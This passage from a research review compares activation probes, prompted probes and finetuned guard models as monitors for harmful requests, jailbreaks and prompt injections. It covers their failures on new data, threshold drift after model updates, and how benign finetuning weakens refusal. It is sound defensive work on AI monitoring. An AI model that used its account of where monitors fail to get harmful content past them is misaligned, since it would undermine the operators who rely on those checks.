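| Jailbreaks | 48.5 | 20.4 | 28.9 | 55.6 |
| Injections hidden in other content | 37.3 | 20.5 | 27.4 | 60.4 |
| Password extraction | 100.0 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 54.1 |

The probe did worse than Prompt Guard 2 on three of the four attack types and better than Llama Guard 3 on three of the four. Fomin writes in the introduction that the probe beat both guards on hidden injections, but Prompt Guard 2 caught nearly twice as many as the probe when the two were compared at Prompt Guard 2's false positive rate.

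Each guard did best on data close to its intended use. Llama Guard 3 beat the probe by 34 points on harmful requests, and the probe scored higher only on attacks that differ from ordinary harmful content. The probe was also trained on other injection datasets. A Llama-3.1-8B finetuned on Fomin's training data would make a fairer comparison, but he didn't train one.

Two detectors finetuned specifically to catch injections also did poorly in Fomin's tests. Both were based on the same small model. ProtectAI's detector missed 92% of hidden injections, while Deepset's caught nearly all of them but also flagged 82% of harmless prompts.

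### How much of a collapse is the threshold's fault?

The worst results for probes come from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*. They trained support vector machines, another kind of simple classifier, on the last token's final-layer activation in seven language models. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same sources. The researchers say it fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on new datasets, though their results include a few drops as small as 4 points.

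Each new dataset contained only one class, so accuracy is the true positive rate on HarmBench and AdvBench, which are all harmful, and one minus the false positive rate on Dolly, which is all harmless. A classifier that flagged every prompt would score 100% on HarmBench, so accuracy on any one of these datasets doesn't show how well the classifier ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones.

Together, the figures do limit what the AUROC could be. If a probe catches a share t of the harmful prompts and flags a share f of the harmless ones, its AUROC on those two datasets must satisfy

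t(1 − f) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − t).

The limits follow because the true positive rate never falls as the false positive rate rises. The curve of true against false positive rates therefore lies between 0 and t to the left of f, and between t and 1 to the right. The table applies these limits to four of the probes, using Dolly and HarmBench.

| Backbone and harmful training set | Dolly flagged | HarmBench caught | Possible AUROC |
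|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 0.25–0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.00–0.95 |
| Gemma-3-27B, BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 0.13–0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, BeaverTailsEval | 12.4% | 21.0% | 0.18–0.90 |

The Llama-3.1-70B probe missed nearly all of the HarmBench prompts, a drop of 99 points, but its ranking of them could have been anywhere from almost perfect to almost exactly backwards. Across all 28 combinations of probe and harmful dataset, the upper limit on ranking quality is between 0.83 and 0.95.

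A misplaced threshold can't be the whole explanation, though, because the probes both missed more harmful prompts and flagged more harmless ones. If the new data had only lowered every score, the probes would have flagged fewer harmless prompts. In half of the 28 combinations, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful dataset.

Later measurements help to separate poor ranking from a poorly chosen threshold. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, scored the harmful prompts of each left-out dataset against a shared pool of harmless ones, which gives an AUROC even for datasets that contain only harmful prompts. On HarmBench, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.81, well above chance, whereas Fomin's similar probe had caught only 43% of the prompts at a threshold of 0.5. The low catch rate therefore made the probe's ranking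 look worse than it was. But a better threshold would not have been enough, because the probe caught only 24% at a 1% false positive rate. Wang and colleagues' probes may have ranked prompts less well, since each was trained on only two datasets.

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured ranking and thresholds separately. It trained boosted decision trees on attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on others, from a frozen Llama-3.1-8B. AUROC, which measures ranking, fell from 0.985 on BeaverTails, the source of the training data, to 0.850 on WildJailbreak. F1 at the original threshold fell from 0.925 to 0.559. Using the best threshold for WildJailbreak raised F1 only to 0.678, recovering about a third of the loss. Worse ranking explains part of the rest, but F1 also depends on the proportion of harmful prompts, which differs between the datasets.

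Setting a nearly ideal threshold required no WildJailbreak labels. Rescaling the scores on BeaverTails to match actual probabilities raised F1 to 0.667. The same rescaling made the probabilities less accurate on prompts that had only been translated into another language and back, so it isn't a safe default.

Linear classifiers generalized worse than the trees. On BeaverTails, logistic regression had nearly the same AUROC as the trees, but across all the altered and new datasets it averaged 0.55, compared with 0.75 for the trees. These datasets included harsh tests such as encoded text. The default threshold also worked poorly on many of Fomin's datasets, where the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73.

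### What the probes had learned

Wang and colleagues ran several tests to find out what their probes relied on. A simple statistical model that counts words and short phrases separated the harmful and harmless training sources with 84% to 100% accuracy, usually above 95%. Good results on those sources therefore don't require understanding harm.

Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of prompts with something harmless while keeping the structure, for instance changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased them, the Llama-3.1-8B probe labelled 96% to 98% correctly, up from about 21%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the phrasing of harmful prompts. They also found that alarming words in harmless questions caused false positives.

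The test with the harmless versions is strong evidence that these probes relied on form. The rephrasing test is weaker evidence because the researchers did not rephrase any harmful prompts. A probe that labelled all text rewritten by GPT-4o as harmless would get the same result. Luo and colleagues show that changing only one class can be misleading. Their detector reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89 when they encoded only the harmful prompts, in base64 for example, but only about 0.5 when they encoded both classes, so it had been detecting the encoding.

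Grammar may also have contributed to the errors on new data. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca contains many instructions, so a probe could do well at separating the two datasets by classifying questions as harmful. It would then miss the commands in AdvBench and HarmBench and flag harmless questions in Dolly. Wang and colleagues found this pattern of errors but did not test the explanation directly.

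These results reflect the training data as well as the method. Llorente-Saguer's probes ranked prompts well on harmful datasets outside their training data, and Wu and Wei's could separate requests that differed only in the words that made them harmful. So frozen activations contain information beyond phrasing, but training does little to make a probe use that information if phrasing already predicts the labels.

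Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful. The models flagged at least 96% of AdvBench and HarmBench and almost none of the harmless prompts. The probes caught only 23% to 46% of AdvBench, whether they used the first, middle or last layer. This is probably because the model did not need to judge the prompt's harmfulness at the token where the probe took its activation.

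### Asking the model to classify the prompt first

If that is the reason, adding a question about harm after the prompt, as Cunningham and colleagues did, should help. Tillman (2025) calls this prompted probing in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, and recommends it when some extra computation is available because it needs fewer labels than ordinary probing and generalises well.

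David and Fomin tested the idea in October 2026 with LODO on 13 datasets, nine of which contained malicious prompts. After each prompt, they added an instruction to begin the reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign, and they trained a linear probe on the final activation. The model processes 29 extra tokens but doesn't have to write the classification. The operator then discards those tokens so they don't affect the reply to the user.

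To find out whether the wording mattered, they also asked the model to classify the input as "A" or "B", without saying what the letters meant. The table gives averages over the nine left-out datasets.

| Backbone | Added instruction | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.90 | 31% |
| | A or B | 0.93 | 22% |
| | Malicious or benign | 0.94 | 51% |
| Gemma-4-12B | None | 0.92 | 18% |
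| | A or B | 0.94 | 35% |
| | Malicious or benign | 0.95 | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 0.94 | 30% |
| | A or B | 0.95 | 34% |
| | Malicious or benign | 0.95 | 35% |

Naming the classes raised AUROC by 0.04 on Llama and 0.03 on Gemma, but barely changed it on Qwen. The meaningless labels "A or B" did about as well on AUROC. But at a 1% false positive rate on Llama, the true positive rate was 28 points higher with the real class names than with "A or B", so an operator who looked only at AUROC would miss most of the benefit.

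The improvement was largest on some of the hardest datasets. On HarmBench with Llama, AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.91, and the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate rose from 24% to 45%. Probes can therefore recover some of the ranking accuracy they lose on new data without any change to the backbone's weights.

David and Fomin found one reason for the improvement on Gemma. They computed the direction from harmless to malicious prompts separately for each source of attacks. These directions were almost unrelated without an added instruction, with an average cosine of 0.18, but adding an instruction to classify raised the cosine to 0.90. It also raised the AUROC for separating a new source's attacks from harmless prompts, using a direction computed from the other sources, from 0.74 to 0.93. Appending an unrelated fact had nearly the same effect on this measure, so the benefit on Gemma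 may come partly from giving the model a few more tokens in which to process the prompt.

The instruction also helped larger probes that pool many tokens, and five kinds of added text beat no added text in 110 of 120 comparisons. But adding text doesn't solve the problem of new data. Even in the best case, probes caught only about half of the attacks on average at a 1% false positive rate. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself, and they didn't finetune a model for comparison.

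### Detectors that ignore the rule

Sometimes a detector has to apply a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. In August 2026, Sadhu and colleagues tested whether probes and guards use the rule at all. Their main probe uses the difference between the average activations of compliant examples and those of violations. They calibrated it with ten labelled pairs from each source.

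The first test measured how well the score carries over to new sources. It used Llama-3.2-1B as the backbone, pooled the pairs from all but one of eleven datasets (about 100 to 160 pairs in total), and evaluated the score on the dataset left out. The average AUROC was 0.728, the same as for a bag-of-words model, which uses which words occur but not their order.

This tie hides large differences. The table groups the eleven datasets by type.

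| Left-out data | Probe | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|
| OmniCompliance (regulatory cases) | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Three sets of questions on finance, law and medicine | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Seven safety datasets | 0.72 | 0.69 |

On the safety datasets, activations from this small model improved on the words alone by only 0.03. When calibration included no safety data or no compliance data, transfer between the two fell to about chance. A threshold carried over from other sources also failed, with false positive rates of 77% to 94%.

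Sadhu and colleagues point out that the probe's 0.78 on unseen regulatory cases beat Llama Guard 3 (0.69) and SIREN (0.70). The guards did better, though, when they classified each case as a response instead of a prompt. Llama Guard 3 then scored 0.75, WildGuard 0.88 and Qwen3Guard 0.91. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, which were finetuned for safety, therefore generalised to regulatory cases better than the probe did, although they were seven or eight times as large as its backbone.

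The researchers tested whether detectors used the rule by removing or replacing it. With calibration examples from the same kind of cases, the probe had an AUROC of 0.952 with the correct rule and 0.955 with either no rule or a rule from an unrelated area. Its AUROC fell to 0.563 when it was given the rule without the scenario. The researchers call this failure to use the rule "rule blindness". In most of these cases, the scenario alone reveals the answer, so the probe never had to learn to apply the rule.

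They therefore built a benchmark in which neither the rule nor the scenario alone determines the answer. In one example, the rule lets a bank apply simplified checks only to dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. Applying them to a dormant account with $2,500 breaks the rule if the account is retail but not if it is institutional. A second version of the rule swaps the limits, which reverses both answers. The benchmark has 200 such sets of four cases.

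| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.50 |
| Difference-of-means probe, calibrated on other cases | 0.50–0.54 |
| Best probe trained on the benchmark (MLP on Qwen3-8B) | 0.67 |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 |
| Latent Policy Guard, given the rule | 0.54 |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-8B, one-word verdict | 0.51 |
| The same model, reasoning step by step | 0.85 |

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard could not have passed, because they classify by a fixed list of harms and did not receive the rule. Testing Latent Policy Guard is fairer, since its developers trained it to judge text against a policy the user supplies. It identified the relevant rule 91% to 95% of the time. But when Sadhu and colleagues replaced the violated rule with one that permitted the same behaviour, its verdict changed in only 7% of cases.

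On this task, letting Llama-3.1-8B write out its reasoning made more difference than the choice between freezing and finetuning. Its score rose from chance to 0.85, though the researchers tested this on only a fifth of the cases and did not match the amount of computation. More training data might also help a probe, since the benchmark has only 800 cases and Wu and Wei's probes needed more labels than that to judge well whether content broke a policy clause.

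### Finetuned guards learn shortcuts too

Finetuned guards, like probes, can learn misleading patterns from their training data. Developers often train guards on responses from models that refuse harmful requests, so almost every refusal in the data is labeled harmless. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tests nine guard models from six families and describes the resulting shortcut, in which a guard treats the wording of a refusal as a sign that a response is harmless. The researchers suppressed the shortcut inside the models while largely preserving their normal performance, and this also worked on a held-out dataset.

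Guards can also lose a lot of accuracy on new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that ten guards were 6.5 to 57.2 points less accurate on novel prompts than on public benchmarks. New prompts can make a classifier worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, as well as making its threshold unsuitable. The ranking worsened when Alderete and colleagues used WildJailbreak to test finetuned classifiers with new heads.

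### Which method copes better with new data?

Finetuning did better in the comparisons that come closest to varying only the method. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes and finetuned models on the same synthetic conversations, after removing examples whose wording gave away the label. On six new datasets, their finetuned Llama-3.1-8B did better on average than a probe on the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Cunningham and colleagues also found that full finetuning beat linear probes on new jailbreaks. Both studies used thousands of varied examples, which may have left finetuning fewer shortcuts to learn. The result could differ with the one-class datasets that Fomin used.

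The evidence for probes is stronger when they are compared with guards that developers trained for another purpose. Fomin's probe beat Llama Guard 3 on injections and password extraction, probably because the probe was trained on related attacks. An operator with access to the activations and labeled examples of attacks like those expected can therefore add a probe where an existing guard is weak. The new prompts must still resemble the training data in other ways. A difference in length alone can cause errors, since Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes flag too much in long contexts.

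Prompted models do well when a classifier's training data are narrow. When Wang and colleagues prompted models directly, the models identified nearly all of the harmful requests that the probes missed, and the 8B model that Alderete and colleagues prompted beat their much smaller finetuned classifiers on WildJailbreak. However, the probes and prompted models used different amounts of computation, and the advantage can disappear on other attacks. Fomin's prompted Llama-3.1-8B caught only 7% of hidden injections, compared with 65% for the probe at the same false positive rate. Its results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

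A direct test would be to finetune Llama-3.1-8B on Fomin's data, leaving out one dataset at a time, and compare each finetuned model with a probe on the original model. Using the same pool of harmless prompts for every left-out dataset would make the rankings comparable. With 17 datasets and the 15 random seeds that Alderete and colleagues used, this would take 255 finetuning runs, not counting any search for learning rates. Each logistic regression takes only minutes, which may be why researchers have run this test on probes but not on finetuned models.

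## Should a probe read harmfulness or refusal, and does it survive changes to the model?

A probe for harmful requests should usually read harmfulness, because a probe that reads refusal misses the harmful requests that the model is about to answer. After many changes to the monitored model, harmfulness probes still rank harmful requests above harmless ones, but their thresholds hold up less well. One update raised a probe's false positive rate from 1% to 15% while its AUROC hardly changed.

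### Three possible targets

A safety probe can detect that a request is harmful, that the model is about to refuse, or that the response is harmful. These three signals mostly agree because models trained for safety refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, but the signals differ when the model makes a mistake.

| Request | Model's reply | Ideal harmfulness probe | Ideal refusal probe |
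|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | Flags | Flags |
| Harmful | Complies | Flags | Misses |
| Harmless | Refuses | Passes | Flags |
| Harmless | Complies | Passes | Passes |

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and answers the other ten. A perfect refusal probe flags only the 90, so its true positive rate is 90%, but it blocks none of the requests the model would have answered. A harmfulness probe that catches 70% of harmful requests, at the same rate whether or not the model refuses them, would block about seven of the ten.

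A probe on the prompt can only predict whether the response will be harmful, because the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on another. Luo and colleagues point out that a score shown to measure harmful intent may not predict harmful output. A failed jailbreak still has harmful intent, so a filter based on such a score could block attacks that would have failed and let successful ones through. To detect harm in responses, a developer needs labelled responses and a probe on the response tokens.

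### Labels and token position

If the training set contains only harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers, "harmful" and "refused" are the same label. The probe can then learn either one, and which it learns depends partly on the token it reads.

A chat model receives each request inside a template, whose fixed tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The request therefore ends a few tokens before the prompt does. The activations at the request's last token and at the prompt's last token can both reflect the whole request, but the model computes the first word of its reply at the prompt's last token.

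Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied requests that models wrongly answered or wrongly refused. They found that activations grouped by harmfulness at the request's last token, and at the template's last token by whether the model went on to refuse. Harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to other harmful requests at the first position, but closer to answered harmless requests at the second. Harmless requests that the model refused lay closer to other harmless requests at the first position, but closer to refused harmful requests at the second.

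*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* then tested whether the two directions affect the model differently. The researchers gave the model a harmless request and asked whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the directions differ, but it is less clear what the refusal direction represents. In a discussion of the paper, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may just make refusal words more likely.

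They also found that harmfulness directions vary more between types of harm than refusal directions do. A harmfulness probe may therefore need training examples from every category it has to cover.

Latent Guard, a detector built on the harmfulness activations, caught 75% of the persuasion-based jailbreaks tested on a Qwen2 model, while Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%. Zhao and colleagues chose test prompts that had got past the model, which are the ones a monitor most needs to catch. But these figures are only true positive rates, so they don't show which detector is better at an equal false positive rate.

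A probe at the template's last token can inherit the model's tendency to refuse too much. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained probes at both positions on eight chat models, using the same labels. They tested the probes on harmful requests from new sources and on the hard part of OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

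| Probe position | New harmful requests flagged | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Request's last token | 27–51% | 1–6% |
| Template's last token | 97–99% | 47–83% |

The probe at the template caught nearly all the harmful requests but also flagged many harmless ones. The probe at the request missed 49% to 73% of the harmful requests. A developer who moves a probe by a few tokens therefore also has to choose a new threshold. These figures don't show which position ranks prompts better, because a lower threshold would let the probe at the request catch more harmful requests.

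David and Fomin asked the model to classify the prompt, which changes the role of the last token again. The next word would then be a judgment about whether the prompt is harmful instead of the start of a reply, which may be why the method improved some probes.

### What benign finetuning does to the probe

Developers often finetune chat models on harmless data, which can make them refuse fewer harmful requests. Cao and colleagues asked whether such models stop distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or still distinguish them but refuse less often.

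They made 138 finetuned versions of the eight models, which have 8 to 32 billion parameters. They used five training sets: three of general instructions or coding tasks, one of school maths problems and one of medical questions. Most runs used LoRA on 1,600 examples, and 18 used full finetuning. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. Training on general instructions or coding tasks caused nearly all of these increases.

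The researchers trained their probes on the original models and applied them unchanged to the finetuned ones. They measured separation as the difference between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of scores within each class. The table gives the median share of the original separation that remained.

| Probe | Request: refusal weakened | Request: refusal kept | Template: refusal weakened | Template: refusal kept |
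|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Refitted linear | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen MLP | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Frozen linear, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen linear, detecting long requests | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

At the request's last token, the frozen probe had an AUROC of at least 0.9987 in every finetuned model, including one that answered 92% of harmful requests. At the original threshold, it missed at most 3% of harmful requests in any of these models. At the template's last token, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models with weakened refusal.

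A probe at the template tends to miss the harmful requests that matter most, the ones the finetuned models answered. On a scale where the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1, these requests had a median of 0.39 at the template, compared with 0.62 for the harmful requests the models refused. At the request's last token, the median for the answered requests was still 0.95.

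The near-perfect scores come partly from dataset shortcuts, because the harmful and harmless requests had different sources. On requests from other sources, the original probes had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.96 against ordinary prompts, and finetuning lowered the AUROC at the request by up to 0.07. The probe at the request therefore mostly survives finetuning.

### Information moved and information lost

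Finetuning can make a frozen probe fail by moving the information it needs to another direction, or by removing some or all of it. Suppose activations for harmful inputs centre on (2, 0) and those for harmless inputs on (−2, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. For a probe that reads the first coordinate, the separation between the two centres is 4. If finetuning moves the centres to (0, 2) and (0, −2), the separation falls to 0 for the frozen probe, but refitting the probe restores it to 4. If finetuning instead moves them to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the separation falls to 2, and refitting can't increase it.

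The models with weakened refusal showed both effects at the template's last token. The frozen probe lost 0.62 of the original separation, and refitting recovered 0.29, nearly half of the loss. A linear probe could no longer recover the remaining 0.33 at that token. The split is approximate because it compares medians, and a refitted nonlinear probe might recover more.

This loss is limited to the template, because the separation held at the request's last token. Even at the template, the frozen probe's AUROC never fell below 0.981, so a new threshold would still separate most requests. Finetuning also shifted the length probe's readings at the template token, so it disturbs that token in general, but the harmfulness readings followed the change in refusal much more closely than the length readings did.

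Activations at the request's last token also moved, typically by about half the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, but the separation along the probe's direction stayed intact. Finetuning on other tasks can therefore change the activations a lot without distorting the features in a way that hurts a safety probe.

A probe at the template can still help track refusal. Across the 138 models, those that answered harmful requests more often after finetuning tended to keep less separation (a rank correlation of −0.87). Operators could use this separation to compare finetuned versions of one model without generating replies. Comparing different models this way would be misleading, because versions of Gemma-3-12B with little change in refusal kept less separation than versions of Qwen3-32B whose refusal had weakened.

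### Moving a probe to a successor model

Replacing a base model with a successor trained from it can be a much larger change. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a distilled reasoning model finetuned on about 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek-R1. The probes averaged the representations of the last eight tokens of the raw prompt, with no chat template.

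The training data came from XSTest, which pairs unsafe prompts with safe ones that use the same alarming words. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors. Yet AUROC on held-out XSTest prompt types changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, from starting values of 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench, which was not in the training data, AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

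A probe measures only how far an activation lies along the probe's weight vector w, so movement at right angles to w doesn't change the score. If rotation were the only change and the classes were round clouds of equal size, a rotation of θ would leave cos θ of the separation, or 87% at 30°. That would lower an AUROC of 0.93 to about 0.90. The distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than expected from their rotations.

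Transfer also preserves a probe's weaknesses. At the default threshold, the probes on the base models flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. But they flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound harmful, and that share rose to between 38% and 68% on the distilled models. The base models' probes had an AUROC of only 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that used only the text, so these probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

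Other studies found larger losses. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen probes on updated versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases after LoRA finetuning and in 54% after QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantised model (one whose weights are stored with fewer bits). Quantisation alone caused such a drop in at most 3% of cases. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast, with ordinary probes losing 8 to 10 points of AUROC after Qwen2.5-3B was finetuned to refuse.

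Token position may explain part of the disagreement, since Duan's probes used the template's last token. Duan's harmfulness data were also harder, with a median starting AUROC of 0.946. If scores in each class follow a normal distribution, AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the separation between the classes and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe that starts at an AUROC of 0.946 and keeps 38% of its separation falls to about 0.73. If d starts at 8, the same proportional loss leaves an AUROC of 0.98, so a probe tested on easy data can lose most of its separation with little change in AUROC.

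Large drops affected 36% of Duan's harmfulness probes but only 8% of those he calls "refusal-compliance" probes. He labelled the prompts for the latter as safe or unsafe according to XSTest, not by whether the model refused them, so the difference doesn't show that refusal is the more stable target.

### Why the threshold can fail while AUROC stays the same

Adding the same amount to every score keeps their order, and so leaves AUROC unchanged, but it changes how many harmless prompts score above a fixed threshold T. If harmless scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, the false positive rate is

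FPR = 1 − Φ((T − μ)/s).

Suppose harmless prompts have a mean score of 0, harmful ones have a mean of 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1%. The table shows what happens if an update changes the scores and the operator keeps the old threshold.

| Change to every score | FPR | TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Add 1 | 9% | 95% | 0.983 |
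| Subtract 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 6% | 93% | 0.983 |

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, ran 18 tests on 16 public model updates, setting each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update. After the update, the false positive rate had at least doubled in ten tests, fallen by more than half in one, and stayed closer to the target in the other seven. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

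The false positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B v0.1 replaced the base version. The true positive rate also rose, from 40% to 79%, but only because the old threshold was now too loose. When Shire and Kim reset the threshold to bring the false positive rate back to 1%, the true positive rate was only 35%. Updating Mistral-7B-Instruct from v0.1 to v0.2 made the old threshold too strict, and the true positive rate fell from 74% to 37%.

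Eight of the ten increases came from a group of nine tests, most of which went from a base model to an instruction-tuned one. Those tests also used raw prompts, while most of the others used chat templates, so the type of update may not be the cause. Small neural-network probes had the same problem as linear ones in that group. Their false positive rate at least doubled in seven of the nine tests.

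Changes in both the mean and the spread of the harmless scores mattered. Shire and Kim rescaled the old harmless scores to have the new mean and standard deviation, then used them to predict the change in the false positive rate. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90% of 63 cases. In the 22 cases where the rate had clearly moved, it was that close 77% of the time, compared with 41% when they adjusted only the mean.

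### Keeping a probe working

Checking the false positive rate after an update requires no new labels. An operator can keep the harmless prompts used to set the original threshold, run them through the new model and count how many the probe flags. Shire and Kim tested a version of this check that estimates the rate from the mean and spread of the scores. Across many layers, it detected 92% of cases where the rate had doubled or halved and raised no alarm in 90% of the others. A check based on large drops in AUROC detected only 2%.

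Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored prompts brought the average false positive rate to within 2% of its target in all nine tests of the first group. The stored prompts must resemble the traffic for which the operator set the threshold. Resetting the threshold cannot restore lost separation between the classes, so operators still need labelled harmful prompts to check the true positive rate.

If the ranking has worsened, the operator can run the original labelled prompts through the new model and refit the probe. This takes little computation, and in 42 cases that Duan examined, it recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

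Duan also tested a repair that needs no labels. He ran the same prompts through the old and new models, learned a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although he counted a case as repaired if it regained half the lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70. Shire and Kim found that one version of this repair left the false positive rate off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine tests of the first group, so the operator still has to check the threshold after realigning the activations.

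Keeping a copy of the old model solely for the probe would avoid these repairs, but the operator would then have to run a second large model, which would remove the probe's main compute advantage.

### Keeping a guard model working

A separate guard model reads text, so updating the monitored model doesn't change the guard's score for a given prompt or response. But the new model may write different kinds of responses, so a guard that screens responses still needs testing on them. Finetuning the guard itself, for example to adapt it to a company's domain, is a larger risk.

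In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) finetuned three guards on 2,000 ordinary, harmless instructions. Granite Guardian's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 85% to 0%, and the distance between its average harmful and harmless activations fell to zero. Llama Guard 3 lost about a quarter of its separation. WildGuard kept its separation relative to the spread of its activations, but its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 35% to 5%. A guard's verdicts can therefore stop being useful even when its activations still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

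These results are a warning more than an estimate of how often guards fail. The refusal rates come from only 20 harmful prompts, and the researchers counted refusals by searching for keywords, which is a poor measure for models designed to output a safety verdict. Llama Guard 3's refusal rate was only 5% before finetuning and 15% after. Granite Guardian's separation of exactly zero could also mean that its training run failed. The training data had no safety labels, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer finetunes a guard on more examples of harm.

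*UniGuard* tests that case better. It finetuned a small Qwen3Guard model on 1,000 labelled safety cases, rewritten as prompts, responses, conversations and records of AI agents at work. Average F1 on three new kinds of input rose by 45 points, with almost no loss on the older benchmarks. The training data included the model's original input formats, which may have helped it keep its earlier performance.

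Upkeep therefore depends on which model changes. Developers have to recheck a probe after every update to the monitored model, but repairing it takes little work. A separate guard needs most of its upkeep when they retrain it, because the new version has to pass tests on every harm the previous version covered as well as the new harms.

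## How should a harm detector be built on this evidence?

If a developer can read the monitored model's activations, the best-supported design is a cascade. A probe scores every exchange using almost no extra compute, and a finetuned language model checks only the small share that score highly. This works even if the probe doesn't outperform the finetuned model, as long as it uses little compute and makes somewhat different mistakes.

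The probe still has to be good, because the second classifier never receives the harmful exchanges that the probe misses. Three detectors for large commercial models show what helps. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes Anthropic's detector of requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Kramár and colleagues built theirs to find cyberattack requests sent to Google's Gemini. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for Reflection AI's model Beam. Nobody has tested the three designs on the same data, so the evidence for each design choice comes mostly from comparisons within one study.

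### Layers

At each token, Anthropic's linear probe joins the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one vector and computes a weighted sum of its entries. The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past Anthropic's safeguards. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against it, and more succeeded against every version that used fewer layers.

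Reading every layer adds little computation when the detector runs. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion. Training is harder because the activations take up so much space. At two bytes per number, the activations from all 46 layers take up 0.38 megabytes per token, or 3.8 gigabytes for an exchange of 10,000 tokens. Anthropic's researchers found that moving this much data took far longer than recomputing it, so they recomputed the activations during training and trained several probes at once on each batch.

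With few labels, it is better to start with a probe on a single middle layer, since Wu and Wei's all-layer probe needed thousands of labels to outperform their single-layer one. The probes for Gemini and Beam also use one layer each, but neither study tested a probe on all layers, so these results don't show that one layer is enough. If there is some computation to spare, appending a question about harm can also reduce the number of labels needed. If there is none, another option is to train probes on sparse autoencoder features, which Tillman found did better than probes on raw activations.

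### Pooling

Pooling matters most when prompts in deployment are longer than those in training. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made these long prompts by adding code repositories to short requests. The table gives the results in percent. The last column is a weighted average of the errors on nine test sets, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic.

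| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
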